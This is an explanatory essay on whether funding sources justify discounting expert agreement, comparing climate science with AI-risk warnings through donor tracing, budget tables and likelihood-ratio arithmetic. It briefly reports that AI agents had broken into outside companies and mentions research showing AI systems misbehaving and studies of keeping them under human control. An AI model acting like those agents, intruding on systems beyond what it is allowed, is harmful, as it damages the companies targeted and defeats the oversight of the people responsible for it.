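# When funding is a reason to discount expert agreement: climate science and AI risk compared

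## The charge that money explains the agreement

A funding argument is the claim that experts' agreement should count for less because of who pays the experts. Critics have long used it against climate scientists, and in recent years against people who warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Rick Perry, then governor of Texas and a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, made the climate version of the argument at a breakfast in New Hampshire on 17 August 2011. He said that a substantial number of scientists had "manipulated data so that they will have dollars rolling into their projects" (CBS News, *Rick Perry suggests global warming is a hoax*, 2011). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the AI version in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his claim that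 Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors has spent a billion dollars on making them afraid.

In both cases, the critic gives who pays the experts as a reason to believe them less, and says nothing about carbon dioxide or how AI systems behave. That can be reasonable, but how reasonable depends on exactly what the critic alleges, and the allegations differ a good deal.

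### The climate versions

In 2009 the Australian writer Joanne Nova wrote a report called "Climate Money" for a think tank, the Science & Public Policy Institute. DeSmog, a site that campaigns against climate denial, lists her among Australia's prominent sceptics in its profile *Joanne Nova*. She argued that the US government had spent heavily for two decades on looking for a human influence on the climate and had paid almost nobody to look for the opposite. Her argument doesn't require any scientist to be dishonest. BaerbelW (2017), in *Why claiming that climate scientists are in it for the money*, quotes the science journalist John Timmer, who found a graph from the report still circulating on sceptics' websites in 2012. By then, in Timmer's summary, the argument had become that the government pays scientists "specifically to demonstrate that carbon dioxide is the major culprit", which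 accuses it of paying for a particular answer and not just for the search.

Henry Payne made a similar case in *National Review*. Government and foundation money, he wrote, goes "only toward research that advances the warming regulatory agenda", and he thought this a greater threat to scientific integrity than anything the energy industry pays for. (The passage survives in Skeptical Science's *Climate scientists would make more money in other careers*, a page on a website that collects replies to sceptics' arguments.)

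Perry's charge is much harsher, since manipulating data is fraud. Dawson (2011), who covered the speech for a Texas news site, treated it as an escalation in Perry's rhetoric and reported that climate scientists in the state rebutted it within days. Rick Santorum, a former Republican senator, argued more vaguely that people whose jobs depend on a problem will keep finding it, and he named no altered data. On CNN in November 2018, just after the US government published a long assessment of climate damage, he said that many scientists would be looking for work if there were no climate change, and that money drives a lot of them.

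### The AI versions

In the case of AI, much of the charge concerns effective altruism, a loosely organised movement that took shape around 2009 and uses evidence and calculation to work out where money and time do the most good. According to an AFP summary in The Standard, its main causes are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophes, including any caused by AI. Its donors have paid for part of the research on AI safety.

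Sacks drew on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that study AI risk or campaign for strict rules. She traces much of their money to a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement works from the top down and has no grass roots. Open Philanthropy answered that it supports nonpartisan work on managing risks and also expects large benefits from AI.

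A month earlier, Sacks had also accused Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that a firm bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by obtaining rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Jack Clark, a co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. This charge is easily confused with Sacks's other one, that donors give money away to spread alarm. Here a company is accused of spreading alarm to make money, so evidence for one charge is not evidence for the other. Whether alarm does profit AI companies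 is a separate question.

The dispute intensified sharply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and days later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for slower development. Right-wing posters on X began tracing the money behind the warnings, according to *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* by DataRepublican, who is one of them. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump called the people who warn about AI the same ones who had pushed the climate "HOAX". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interpreted the campaign as an attempt to discredit the wider public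 worry about AI before it leads to legislation.

Late that month a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. Many people now call it the White House memo, but *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author is a Trump political adviser who does not work there. The memo says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". A passage on "The Anthropic knot" discusses Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. Most of the rest that Curi and Caputo quote is about values, such as the claim that the movement ranks "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". This is a weak argument about funding, because the family tie to a grantmaker is a reason to ask about money but the movement's alleged values are not.

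Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, disputes this picture. He told AFP that AI safety is only one of the movement's causes and that global health has for years received much more of the movement's money (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

Critics who say that money explains the warnings disagree about whose money it is. Those on the left usually point to the AI industry. Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, argued in March 2023 that apocalyptic talk serves as advertising for AI companies, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), treat doom and hype as parts of the same sales pitch. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues instead that the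 movement rose through the patronage of Silicon Valley magnates because its ideas let them think well of their own wealth.

### What the experts agree on

Climate scientists agree on the finding that human activity, mainly burning fossil fuels, has caused most of the recent warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews the research, called human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021. In the same year, Krista Myers and colleagues published a survey of earth scientists in which 98.7% of the 153 confirmed climate experts said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. There is less agreement on how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will eventually warm the planet, and still less on what governments should do. Perry, however, disputed the finding itself, telling the same audience that scientists were increasingly questioning it. *Rick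 Perry says more and more scientists are questioning global warming* (Holan and Taylor, 2011) rated that claim false.

AI researchers have no such finding. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals about the future of the technology. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was about 5%, and a majority thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. About 70% wanted more research on the safety of AI systems. These answers predate the incidents of 2026 and may well have shifted since, but nobody has shown that AI researchers are nearly as unanimous as climate scientists. Most AI researchers agree that the risk deserves attention, but they differ widely on how large it is.

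Experts do not agree that AI will kill us, so money cannot explain their agreement. To overturn the climate finding, funding bias would have to account for the views of nearly everyone in the field. Experts on AI risk agree less, so a modest bias could shift the balance of opinion among them. But a reader who halves a 5% chance of extinction to allow for that bias is still left with 2.5%, which is a lot.

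### What debunking can do

Most people cannot check a climate model or an AI risk assessment for themselves. They rely on what experts say, and that is a sensible thing to do as long as experts would say something else if the truth were different. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this condition. It is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(expert says yes, if the claim is true) ÷ P(expert says yes, if the claim is false)

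If an expert says yes 80% of the time when a claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, her yes has a likelihood ratio of 4. For a reader who began at even odds, it raises the probability of the claim to 80%. Three such experts who reach their views independently have a joint ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability above 98%. If the others only repeat the first, the ratio stays at 4 however many of them there are. When several experts are open to the same source of error, such as a single funder, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

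Critics can use funding to attack the agreement at either point. They can claim that each expert would have said yes whether or not it was true, which would push the individual ratio towards 1, or that one payer funds them all.

The charge cannot show that the experts are wrong. Calling a belief false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and Trump comes close to it when he moves from a disreputable movement to the verdict that "the whole thing is a hoax", as quoted in Scribner (2026), *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. A leader from *The Economist*, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, describes the same habit when it says that critics find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the same complaint against Sacks, telling Roytburg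 that the fact that some rich people think AI is dangerous is no argument against the danger.

He is right, but his reply does not refute the charge. Sacks can grant that the money proves nothing about AI and still hold that it produced the alarm, in which case the alarm is weak evidence about AI. This is debunking, which attacks how a belief was produced without offering evidence that it is false. Rebutting offers that evidence. The philosopher John Pollock drew the distinction in the 1980s, using the terms "undercutting" and "rebutting" defeaters. If a bathroom scale reads 80 kilograms and then turns out to be stuck at 80, its owner has lost a reason to believe that he weighs 80 kilograms but has not gained a reason to think that he weighs 70, so he has to rely on whatever else he knows about his weight.

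If the funding argument discredits expert agreement, readers are left with the other evidence. On climate, that includes temperature records and the physics of greenhouse gases. On AI, it includes tests of current systems and a number of real incidents, but much less that bears directly on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The funding argument can therefore weaken the AI warnings more than the climate finding, even where it is equally good against expert agreement in both fields.

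### Routes from money to agreement

Money could produce agreement among experts, or the appearance of it, in several ways. Each should leave its own traces.

Perry's version of the charge is that scientists know or suspect the truth but report something else because a grant depends on it. If that happened on a large scale, the original data should contradict the published figures, and teams with other funders should get different answers from the same measurements. Some participant should eventually have talked. The false results should also be ones that bring in grants, and Legal Planet's *Rick Perry Should Be Confined to a Padded Room, Chapter One* (2011) uses this last prediction to answer Perry. It argues that a conspiracy of grant-seekers would never announce that warming is real and serious. They would say that warming might be serious, that nobody really knows, and that more research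 is needed. The reply is clever but not decisive, because a problem that everyone accepts as serious also brings in money, for studies of sea walls and harvests.

A more common reply is that climate scientists are not rich. Skeptical Science says a mid-career researcher takes home about as much as a mid-level IT administrator. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist, once publicly broke down her largest grant. After the university's share, a student's pay and tuition fees, she had about $2,000 a year left, which went on a computer, a conference and publication charges. This rebuts the idea that grants make scientists wealthy, but Perry spoke of dollars rolling into "projects", and a researcher who doesn't get rich from grants still needs the next one to keep the student.

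Experts can also lean towards a payer's view without being dishonest. The Conversation's *What do sugar and climate change have in common?* distinguishes this bias from cynical manipulation and argues that it is weaker. Biased people can still recognise the better argument, so bias decides the outcome only when the evidence is nearly balanced, whereas a cheat can put all his skill into the deception. If that is right, honest bias has little effect on expert judgements about what is warming the planet. It has far more effect on whether experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or 20%, because no body of data settles that question.

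Nova and Payne describe how funding can skew a literature through the choice of topic. Even if every scientist is honest and every paper is correct, the literature can lean one way because nobody paid for research on the other questions. If this has happened, a critic should be able to name the studies that no one has funded, and when somebody does fund one, the result should at least sometimes go against the consensus. A count of papers would then be poor evidence, because it partly reflects what funders were interested in, but each individual result would keep its value. Something similar could happen in AI. Scribner notes that groups with links to effective altruism pay for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Such grants might well produce many sound demonstrations of systems that misbehave and few studies of how often they behave well.

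Under selection, money decides who enters a field and who stays in it, without changing anyone's mind. A reader who spends time on investors' forums described the climate version in a comment on the Skeptical Science page, saying that only believers get funded, whether or not the funding makes them rich, and that believers then review each other's papers. If selection is at work, researchers should hold their views before their first grant. Specialists in neighbouring fields with other sources of funding should be less convinced, as should people who left the field. A study that compared the same scientists before and after a grant would find no change, but this would not refute the critic, who never claimed that grants change minds.

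Selection is probably the most serious of these routes for AI safety, because the field draws worried people even when no funder is choosing them. Forlini reports that many effective altruists took jobs at the leading AI companies because they believed in both the promise and the danger of the technology. A survey that found little concern among them would be surprising. But people also take up a subject because they have looked at the evidence and found it troubling, and then their conviction carries some weight. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP in the Khaleej Times article that the movement's turn to AI had at first put him off and that he had been "totally wrong about it". Selection does not predict converts like him, but he is only one example, and he was at an effective altruism conference.

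The last route is publicity, where money brings some experts' opinions more attention without changing what the experts think. Sacks's complaint about "propaganda money" is a charge of this kind, and partisan outlets have made narrower ones. Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom* accuses the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a pause in AI development, of paying religious groups to carry its message. According to a headline on the Washington Examiner's *effective altruism* page, tech donors are funding a media fellowship to shape coverage of AI. The left's marketing charge is similar, except that the publicity comes from a company instead of a donor. If publicity produces the apparent agreement, experts' answers in anonymous surveys should be milder than the open letters and headlines, and public opinion should move while expert opinion does not. Readers could then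 correct for the publicity fairly simply by reading the surveys.

Sacks's evidence for this route is a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw more benefit than harm in AI. The two publics differ in many ways besides the spending of American philanthropists. Adelstein answered that ordinary people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. That was a fair point in 2025 but is weaker now, since Forlini cites a 2026 *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. But AI agents had broken into outside companies in the meantime, so the public had grounds for worry unrelated to donors' money.

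A critic who establishes one of these routes has not established the others. Proof that a donor paid for a media fellowship is no evidence of forged data. A reader who meets a funding argument should first ask which route it alleges, and can then proceed as follows:

1. Find out who pays the experts, and how many separate payers there are.
2. Work out which conclusion each payer wants.
3. Look for a funding effect, a measured difference in findings between studies with different funders, after allowing for other differences.
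4. Look for support that the funding cannot explain, including testimony against interest, which is a statement that costs the speaker or the speaker's funder money or standing.
5. Set the discount, the reduction in evidential weight that the argument justifies.
6. Ask who pays the accusers.

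## Tracing who pays the experts

It is safer to start with the experts, by listing those whose agreement the argument is about, finding out who pays each of them, and counting how many share a payer. Critics who cite funding usually start from a large total and assume that it reached the experts. A budget that includes solar panels is very weak evidence about the scientists who measured the warming, and a grant to a think tank is weak evidence about a survey that nobody there answered.

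The count depends heavily on which funding ties the reader includes and what the reader treats as one payer. If a professor has a public salary and one private grant, she depends on the donor under a rule that counts every tie, but not under a rule that counts only the main payer. NASA and the National Science Foundation run separate programmes with separate staff, but Congress votes the money for both, so they could count as one payer or two. I doubt that either question has a correct answer. Settling the rules before looking at the names and applying them to both fields matters more, because it is tempting to count every tie on the side one distrusts and only main payers on the other.

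### US spending on climate research

Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* puts federal support for global change research at about $1 billion in 1990, $2.6 billion a year in the 2010s and $4.3 billion in 2023. These figures are nearly right, but they are in 2023 dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) gives the series, compiled from the annual reports of the programme that coordinates this research across 15 federal agencies and departments.

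| Fiscal year | Total (millions of 2023 dollars) | NASA's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1,028 | 763 |
| 2000 | 2,291 | 1,589 |
| 2010 | 2,668 | 1,350 |
| 2020 | 2,677 | 1,597 |
| 2021 | 3,653 | 1,727 |
| 2022 | 3,893 | 1,815 |
| 2023 | 4,247 | 1,774 |

The budget table in *Our Changing Planet*, USGCRP's report to Congress for 2024, lists $4,221 million for 2023, so the peak was about $4.2 billion.

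The 1990 budget was only $664 million, unadjusted for inflation, but that was five times the 1989 budget. Pennisi, in *1990 Budget Preserves Healthy Increase For Global Climate Change Research*, attributed the rise mainly to a broader definition, since NASA had shifted almost $500 million into the programme. Something similar may have happened between 2020 and 2021, when the total rose by $976 million. Nearly two-thirds of that increase came from the National Science Foundation, whose figure rose from $267 million to $709 million, and the Interior Department, whose figure rose from $41 million to $222 million. Agencies decide for themselves which spending to report. The foundation is unlikely to have found two and a half times as much climate research to fund within a year, so I suspect that part of the increase is relabelling.

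Critics often quote much larger totals, which usually include spending on technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined these totals in *Climate Change* (2018). The White House budget office had reported $13.2 billion of proposed climate funding for 2017, of which $9.0 billion (68%) was for clean energy technology and $2.8 billion (21%) was for science. Most of the rest was foreign aid. GAO also reviewed the budget justifications of six agencies that together received most of the money, and found that only 18 of their 533 programmes existed mainly to address climate change. Those 18 accounted for about 6% of the climate funding the six agencies had reported. The other 94% went to work that only partly concerns the climate, and GAO gives nuclear energy research as an example.

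The share for science has also fallen. In an earlier audit, the GAO reported that it dropped from 56% in 1993 to 39% in 2004, while technology's share rose from 36% to 56%. The budget office changed the format of its reports over those years, so the comparison is rough, but the direction is clear enough. Joanne Nova's headline figure in 2009 was $79 billion over two decades, but by her own breakdown only about $32 billion of that was for research.

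Scientists still depend on this funding, even though the total is smaller than claimed. Two or three billion dollars a year pays for most of the climate research done in American universities and government laboratories.

The budget does help test Nova's other claim, that the government paid almost nobody to look for natural causes. NASA's part was $1.8 billion in 2023, more than two-fifths of the total, and much of it goes on observing the Earth from space with instruments that record whatever is there. The NASA missions in GAO's audit include the Solar Radiation and Climate Experiment and the Total Solar Irradiance Sensor, which measure how much energy arrives from the sun. If the sun were causing the warming, as sceptics have often suggested, these instruments ought to show it.

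### One grant, from award to salary

Katharine Hayhoe had about $2,000 a year to spend from a $1.1 million grant. UGA Extension, the University of Georgia's outreach service, reproduces her account of where the rest went. She had four co-investigators at other universities, so her share was about $220,000 over four years, or around $55,000 a year. Her university took a third for buildings and administration, which left $37,000. Nearly all of that went to one graduate student, with about $25,000 for pay and around $10,000 for tuition.

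None of this money went to Hayhoe's salary, which the university would have paid whether or not she won the grant. But nearly all of the student's income depended on the grant. If the other four investigators spent their shares the same way, the $1.1 million supported five students for four years and paid no professors.

Not every grant works like this. American universities often pay professors for nine months of the year and let them draw summer pay from grants, and some researchers have no university salary and depend on one grant after another. Park (2025), in *Fact brief*, gives the example of a $400,000 grant that might pay a scientist a little under $17,000 a year for three years, or about an eighth of the award in total. Park puts average pay for a US climate researcher at about $90,000, so such a grant would be worth nearly a fifth of a typical salary, which most people would notice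 losing.

Students and researchers on short contracts are the most exposed to pressure from a funder. Tenured professors, who write most of the assessments and sign most of the statements, have the least to lose personally, although they need grants to keep a research group going. A critic who wanted to show that funding biases climate science would do best to look at junior researchers and at those who left.

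### Unpaid authors, foreign governments and foundations

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose expert agreement is cited most often, pays its authors no fee. It covers travel for those from developing countries, and its own budget is a few million dollars a year, which is tiny for a body of its reach. The authors work on their employers' time, so tracing who pays them means looking at those employers, which are mostly universities and government institutes. The lack of a fee and the small budget are therefore weak evidence that money isn't the motive, though the panel's defenders sometimes offer them as proof.

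Climate scientists work for employers in many countries. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries, and the US government does not pay the salaries of researchers in Hamburg, Tokyo or Beijing. Germany, Japan, China and Russia each fund their own climate models. These funders are all governments, but their budgets are separate, so a cut in one country, such as the severe ones the United States has made since 2025, does not stop funding in the others. A critic could still say that governments everywhere want the same thing, but that claim is about motives and would need separate evidence.

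Private foundations also fund climate work. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropic funding for reducing climate risk was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, two to three and a half times the federal research budget for that year. Most of it pays for campaigns, policy work and clean energy, and very little for measuring or modelling the climate, so the total is weak support for Payne's complaint about foundation money. This funding could matter a good deal to a study of how climate policy gets made, but it pays for little of the research behind the finding that humans are warming the planet.

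### The donors behind AI safety

In AI safety, far more of the money comes from private donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, publishes its grants in a searchable database. Stephen McAleese, who writes about the field's funding, went through the database in July 2023 and estimated that the funder had given about $336 million to AI safety since it began, around an eighth of all its giving.

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon 2023), the Politico investigation that made this money a political issue, lists several very large grants. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. OpenAI received $30 million in 2017. In 2023 RAND, a much older think tank that does most of its work for the US government, received $5.5 million for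 AI and $10 million for biosecurity. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, received $5.2 million.

About two-thirds of the money on this list went to CSET, whose staff work on technology and national security generally. Its spokesperson told Bordelon that some of its researchers emphasise the harms AI is already causing. Much of what a critic would count as "doomer" money therefore pays for ordinary policy research. But CSET has depended heavily on one donor. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports the same $97 million for 2019 to 2021 and likewise describes the think tank as funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

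The same article shows how easily a trace can go wrong at the last step. Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI, went to work for the Biden administration while Georgetown kept paying his salary. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month, so taxpayers were paying him, even though it looks as if a philanthropist was. The opposite mistake is also possible. In 2023 the National Science Foundation announced a programme of research on safe AI systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. A simple count would list a professor who won one of those awards as publicly funded.

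The second donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of advisers to propose how to divide his money and then publishes the results. In recent years it has distributed tens of millions of dollars a year, most of it for work on AI. The published results are an incomplete record of his giving, since by his own account a large part of it has not appeared on the public page.

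Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Most of the institute's wealth comes from a single gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it a large quantity of the joke cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. The institute recorded the gift at about $665 million. It has since made grants to researchers and campaigners, so an expert can have money from the institute without ever having dealt with Buterin or Tallinn.

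These donors don't choose grantees fully independently. Coefficient Giving also advises other funders, and it tells them that it can usually point them to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar it spends on AI safety from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. When a new donor takes that advice, there is one more funder, but the same people are still choosing the grantees.

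### The billion-dollar total

Sacks's billion-dollar figure is based on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who put the money behind the movement at about $500 million in 2023 and over $1 billion by 2025. A reader might well conclude that spending had doubled in two years.

Much of the difference comes from what she included. In a post on X, which survives in a public bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, she explained that two earlier summaries, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. With it, she wrote, the totals were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The sums are correct:

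$500 million + $665 million = $1,165 million

$883 million + $665 million = $1,548 million

But without the institute neither total reaches a billion. In the smaller one, Buterin's gift makes up 57% of the whole.

It is reasonable to count the gift, since an organisation that campaigns on AI risk holds the money, but not to describe it as money spent on alarming the public. Most of the other figures are grants that donors paid out, while this one is an asset that a nonprofit received. If the institute passes $10 million to a research group, a total that includes both the gift to the institute and the group's income counts that $10 million twice. A careful total would count either what the original donors gave or what the final recipients got.

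The totals are also cumulative. Even the larger one, which covers many years of giving, equals roughly four months of the 2023 US federal budget for climate research. Weiss-Blatt's work is more useful for showing which organisations share donors than for measuring how much they spend.

Others have claimed much larger sums than she did. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes a *New York Post* article about a report from the Bull Moose Project, according to which a network centred on Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The blogger calls the article deceptive. The $5.9 billion is nearly four times Weiss-Blatt's highest total, but the report's own figure for candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations combined is $611 million, about a tenth of that. The rest presumably went to other causes.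 Coefficient Giving has spent heavily on malaria, for instance, which wouldn't influence anyone's opinion of AI.

Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023 was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies between $450 million and $750 million for AI in a single year, more than McAleese found in Coefficient Giving's database for all the years up to mid-2023. Either giving rose very quickly or the two counts use different definitions of the field. The estimate appears in an appeal to other donors, and it supports Coefficient Giving's case that the field needs more money.

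### The Horizon fellowships

The best-documented case of this money reaching Washington is the one Bordelon described in October 2023. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022 with nearly $3 million ($2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people working in government.

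When Chuck Schumer led the Senate, the three senators who were his chief lieutenants on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing regime for AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that the arrangement was a conflict of interest and that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

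Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the funder had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. He added that it funds many people who do not share its concern about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme pursues no policy goals and does not select applicants for their belief in long-term risks. Both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. The senators' offices replied that the senators make their own decisions. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

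Bordelon found a document that weakens the claim about selection. The document, which Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022, said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship. This evidence is what one would expect if the programme had initially preferred believers, but it does not prove that Horizon picked them.

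Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) went further in *Fortune*'s newsletter, describing Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Much of Bordelon's evidence came from public web pages, including Horizon's own list of fellows, so "covertly" is too strong. The critics Bordelon quoted complained more narrowly, and I think fairly, that a visitor to a Senate office who meets a Horizon fellow can't easily tell that a billionaire with a strong interest in AI risk pays the fellow's salary. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows come from.

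The fellowships, however, are weak evidence about expert agreement, because people who say that experts are worried about AI seldom mean junior Senate staff. The fellowships show that money helped bring a view to people in power, which is the publicity route, and perhaps that it affected who got the jobs. They don't show how the researchers who hold the view came to hold it.

### Sorting eight signatories

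In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the best-known statement of agreement on AI risk, a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it. The first ten names on the published list were Bill Gates, Congressman Ted Lieu, and eight AI researchers or heads of AI companies. Those eight make a convenient sample because the organisers, rather than a critic, chose to put them at the top.

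| Signatory | Position in May 2023 | Main payer |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Had just left Google; emeritus professor in Toronto | None of these |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | Public |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | Company |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | Company |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | Company |
| Dawn Song | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Public |
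| Ya-Qin Zhang | Professor, Tsinghua University | Public |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Company |

Companies mainly paid four of the eight experts, public universities mainly paid three, and Hinton had no current employer. Nobody on the list lived mainly on philanthropy, which fits poorly with the claim that a few donors bought the experts' alarm. The claim that AI companies profit from the alarm fits much better, since half of the experts worked for such companies.

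If any tie counts, at least five of the eight had some link to one of the two donors. OpenAI had received its $30 million from Open Philanthropy, which connects Altman and Sutskever to Moskovitz. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Bengio's institute in Montreal had taken an Open Philanthropy grant for safety research in 2017, and Tallinn had been an early investor in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy had also given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million a few months before the center published the statement, so the donor helped pay for collecting the signatures even though it was not supporting most of the signatories.

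An expert's funding category can also change over time. In 2025 Bengio started a nonprofit, LawZero, with money from Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, among others, so a count made today would have to list part of his work as funded by philanthropy. He had signed the statement two years earlier, so in his case, at least, the public warning came before most of the donors' money.

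The answer is very different for another list of experts. Bordelon names four at think tanks who were urging Washington to take long-term AI risk seriously or to license advanced AI: Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott of RAND, Dewey Murdick of CSET, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Open Philanthropy had funded all four experts' employers, and one grant in 2020 was for Scharre's work. Even here the count depends on the rule used, because only Murdick's institution relied on the donor for most of its income. The $15.5 million RAND received is a small part of its budget, but it was probably a large part of RAND's funding for studying AI risk, and I think that is the share that matters for judging its views on AI. RAND and CSET both told Bordelon that funders have no say in their conclusions.

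### How concentrated the money is

One way to compare the two fields is to ask how likely it is that two dollars, drawn at random from the money in a field, came from the same payer. If the payers' shares of the total are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the chance is

*C* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

*C*, the chance that two dollars picked at random come from the same payer, is 1 with one payer and 0.1 with ten equal payers. For US federal climate research in 2023, treating each agency as a payer, NASA's 43% share contributes 0.18 and the National Science Foundation's 19% contributes 0.04. The remaining agencies bring the total to about 0.25. Counting Congress as the only payer makes *C* equal to 1, which is defensible for American scientists but not for the international panel. Even if a fifth of the panel's authors were American and all of those Americans relied on federal money, two authors picked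 at random would both rely on it only one time in 25.

The figures for AI safety philanthropy are much rougher. McAleese's $336 million would be about two-thirds of the $500 million that Weiss-Blatt counted in the same year, which makes *C* at least 0.45 however many donors supplied the rest. They defined the field differently, so I would not rely much on the second digit. But it would take a large error to bring *C* down to the level of the American agencies, let alone that of the world's climate research.

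Climate science and AI risk also differ in how many people decide which research gets funded. The National Science Foundation sends proposals to outside scientists, and thousands of them take part in its reviews each year. A small staff at Coefficient Giving chooses its grants. Peer reviewers belong to the field and may share its assumptions, but many more people have to accept a mistaken idea before it can shape what climate scientists work on.

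Dollar totals only approximate how many experts share a funder, however. The eight signatories form 28 possible pairs. Under the main-payer rule, only one pair, Altman and Sutskever, shared a payer. When any tie counts, Moskovitz's money went to four of the eight, which links six pairs. It links every pair among the four think-tank experts. The funding argument is therefore much stronger against the think tanks and nonprofits than against the famous signatories.

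Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has received money from Open Philanthropy, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether this affected the wording of her survey's questions. But the respondents were chosen for their publications, and such researchers mostly work for universities and technology companies. Probably few of them have ever applied to Moskovitz or Tallinn for funding. If their answers are biased, the more likely sources are their employers and the interest anyone has in believing their own subject is important.

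## Working out which conclusion the payer wants

Funding is a reason to discount expert agreement only if the payer stands to gain from the experts' conclusion. A payer who dislikes the conclusion would have had no motive to push the experts toward it. If a brewery pays for a study that finds beer damages the heart, few people will suspect the brewery of arranging the result.

Direction also changes the arithmetic. Take the expert from earlier, who says yes 80% of the time when a claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Suppose that one in four experts like her simply repeats whatever the payer wants to hear. If the payer wants a yes, the chances of hearing one become:

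claim true: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.85

claim false: 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.40

If the payer wants a yes, the likelihood ratio of a yes falls from 4 to about 2.1. If the payer wants a no, the same amount of corruption leaves the ratio at 4, because the chance of a yes is then 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false.

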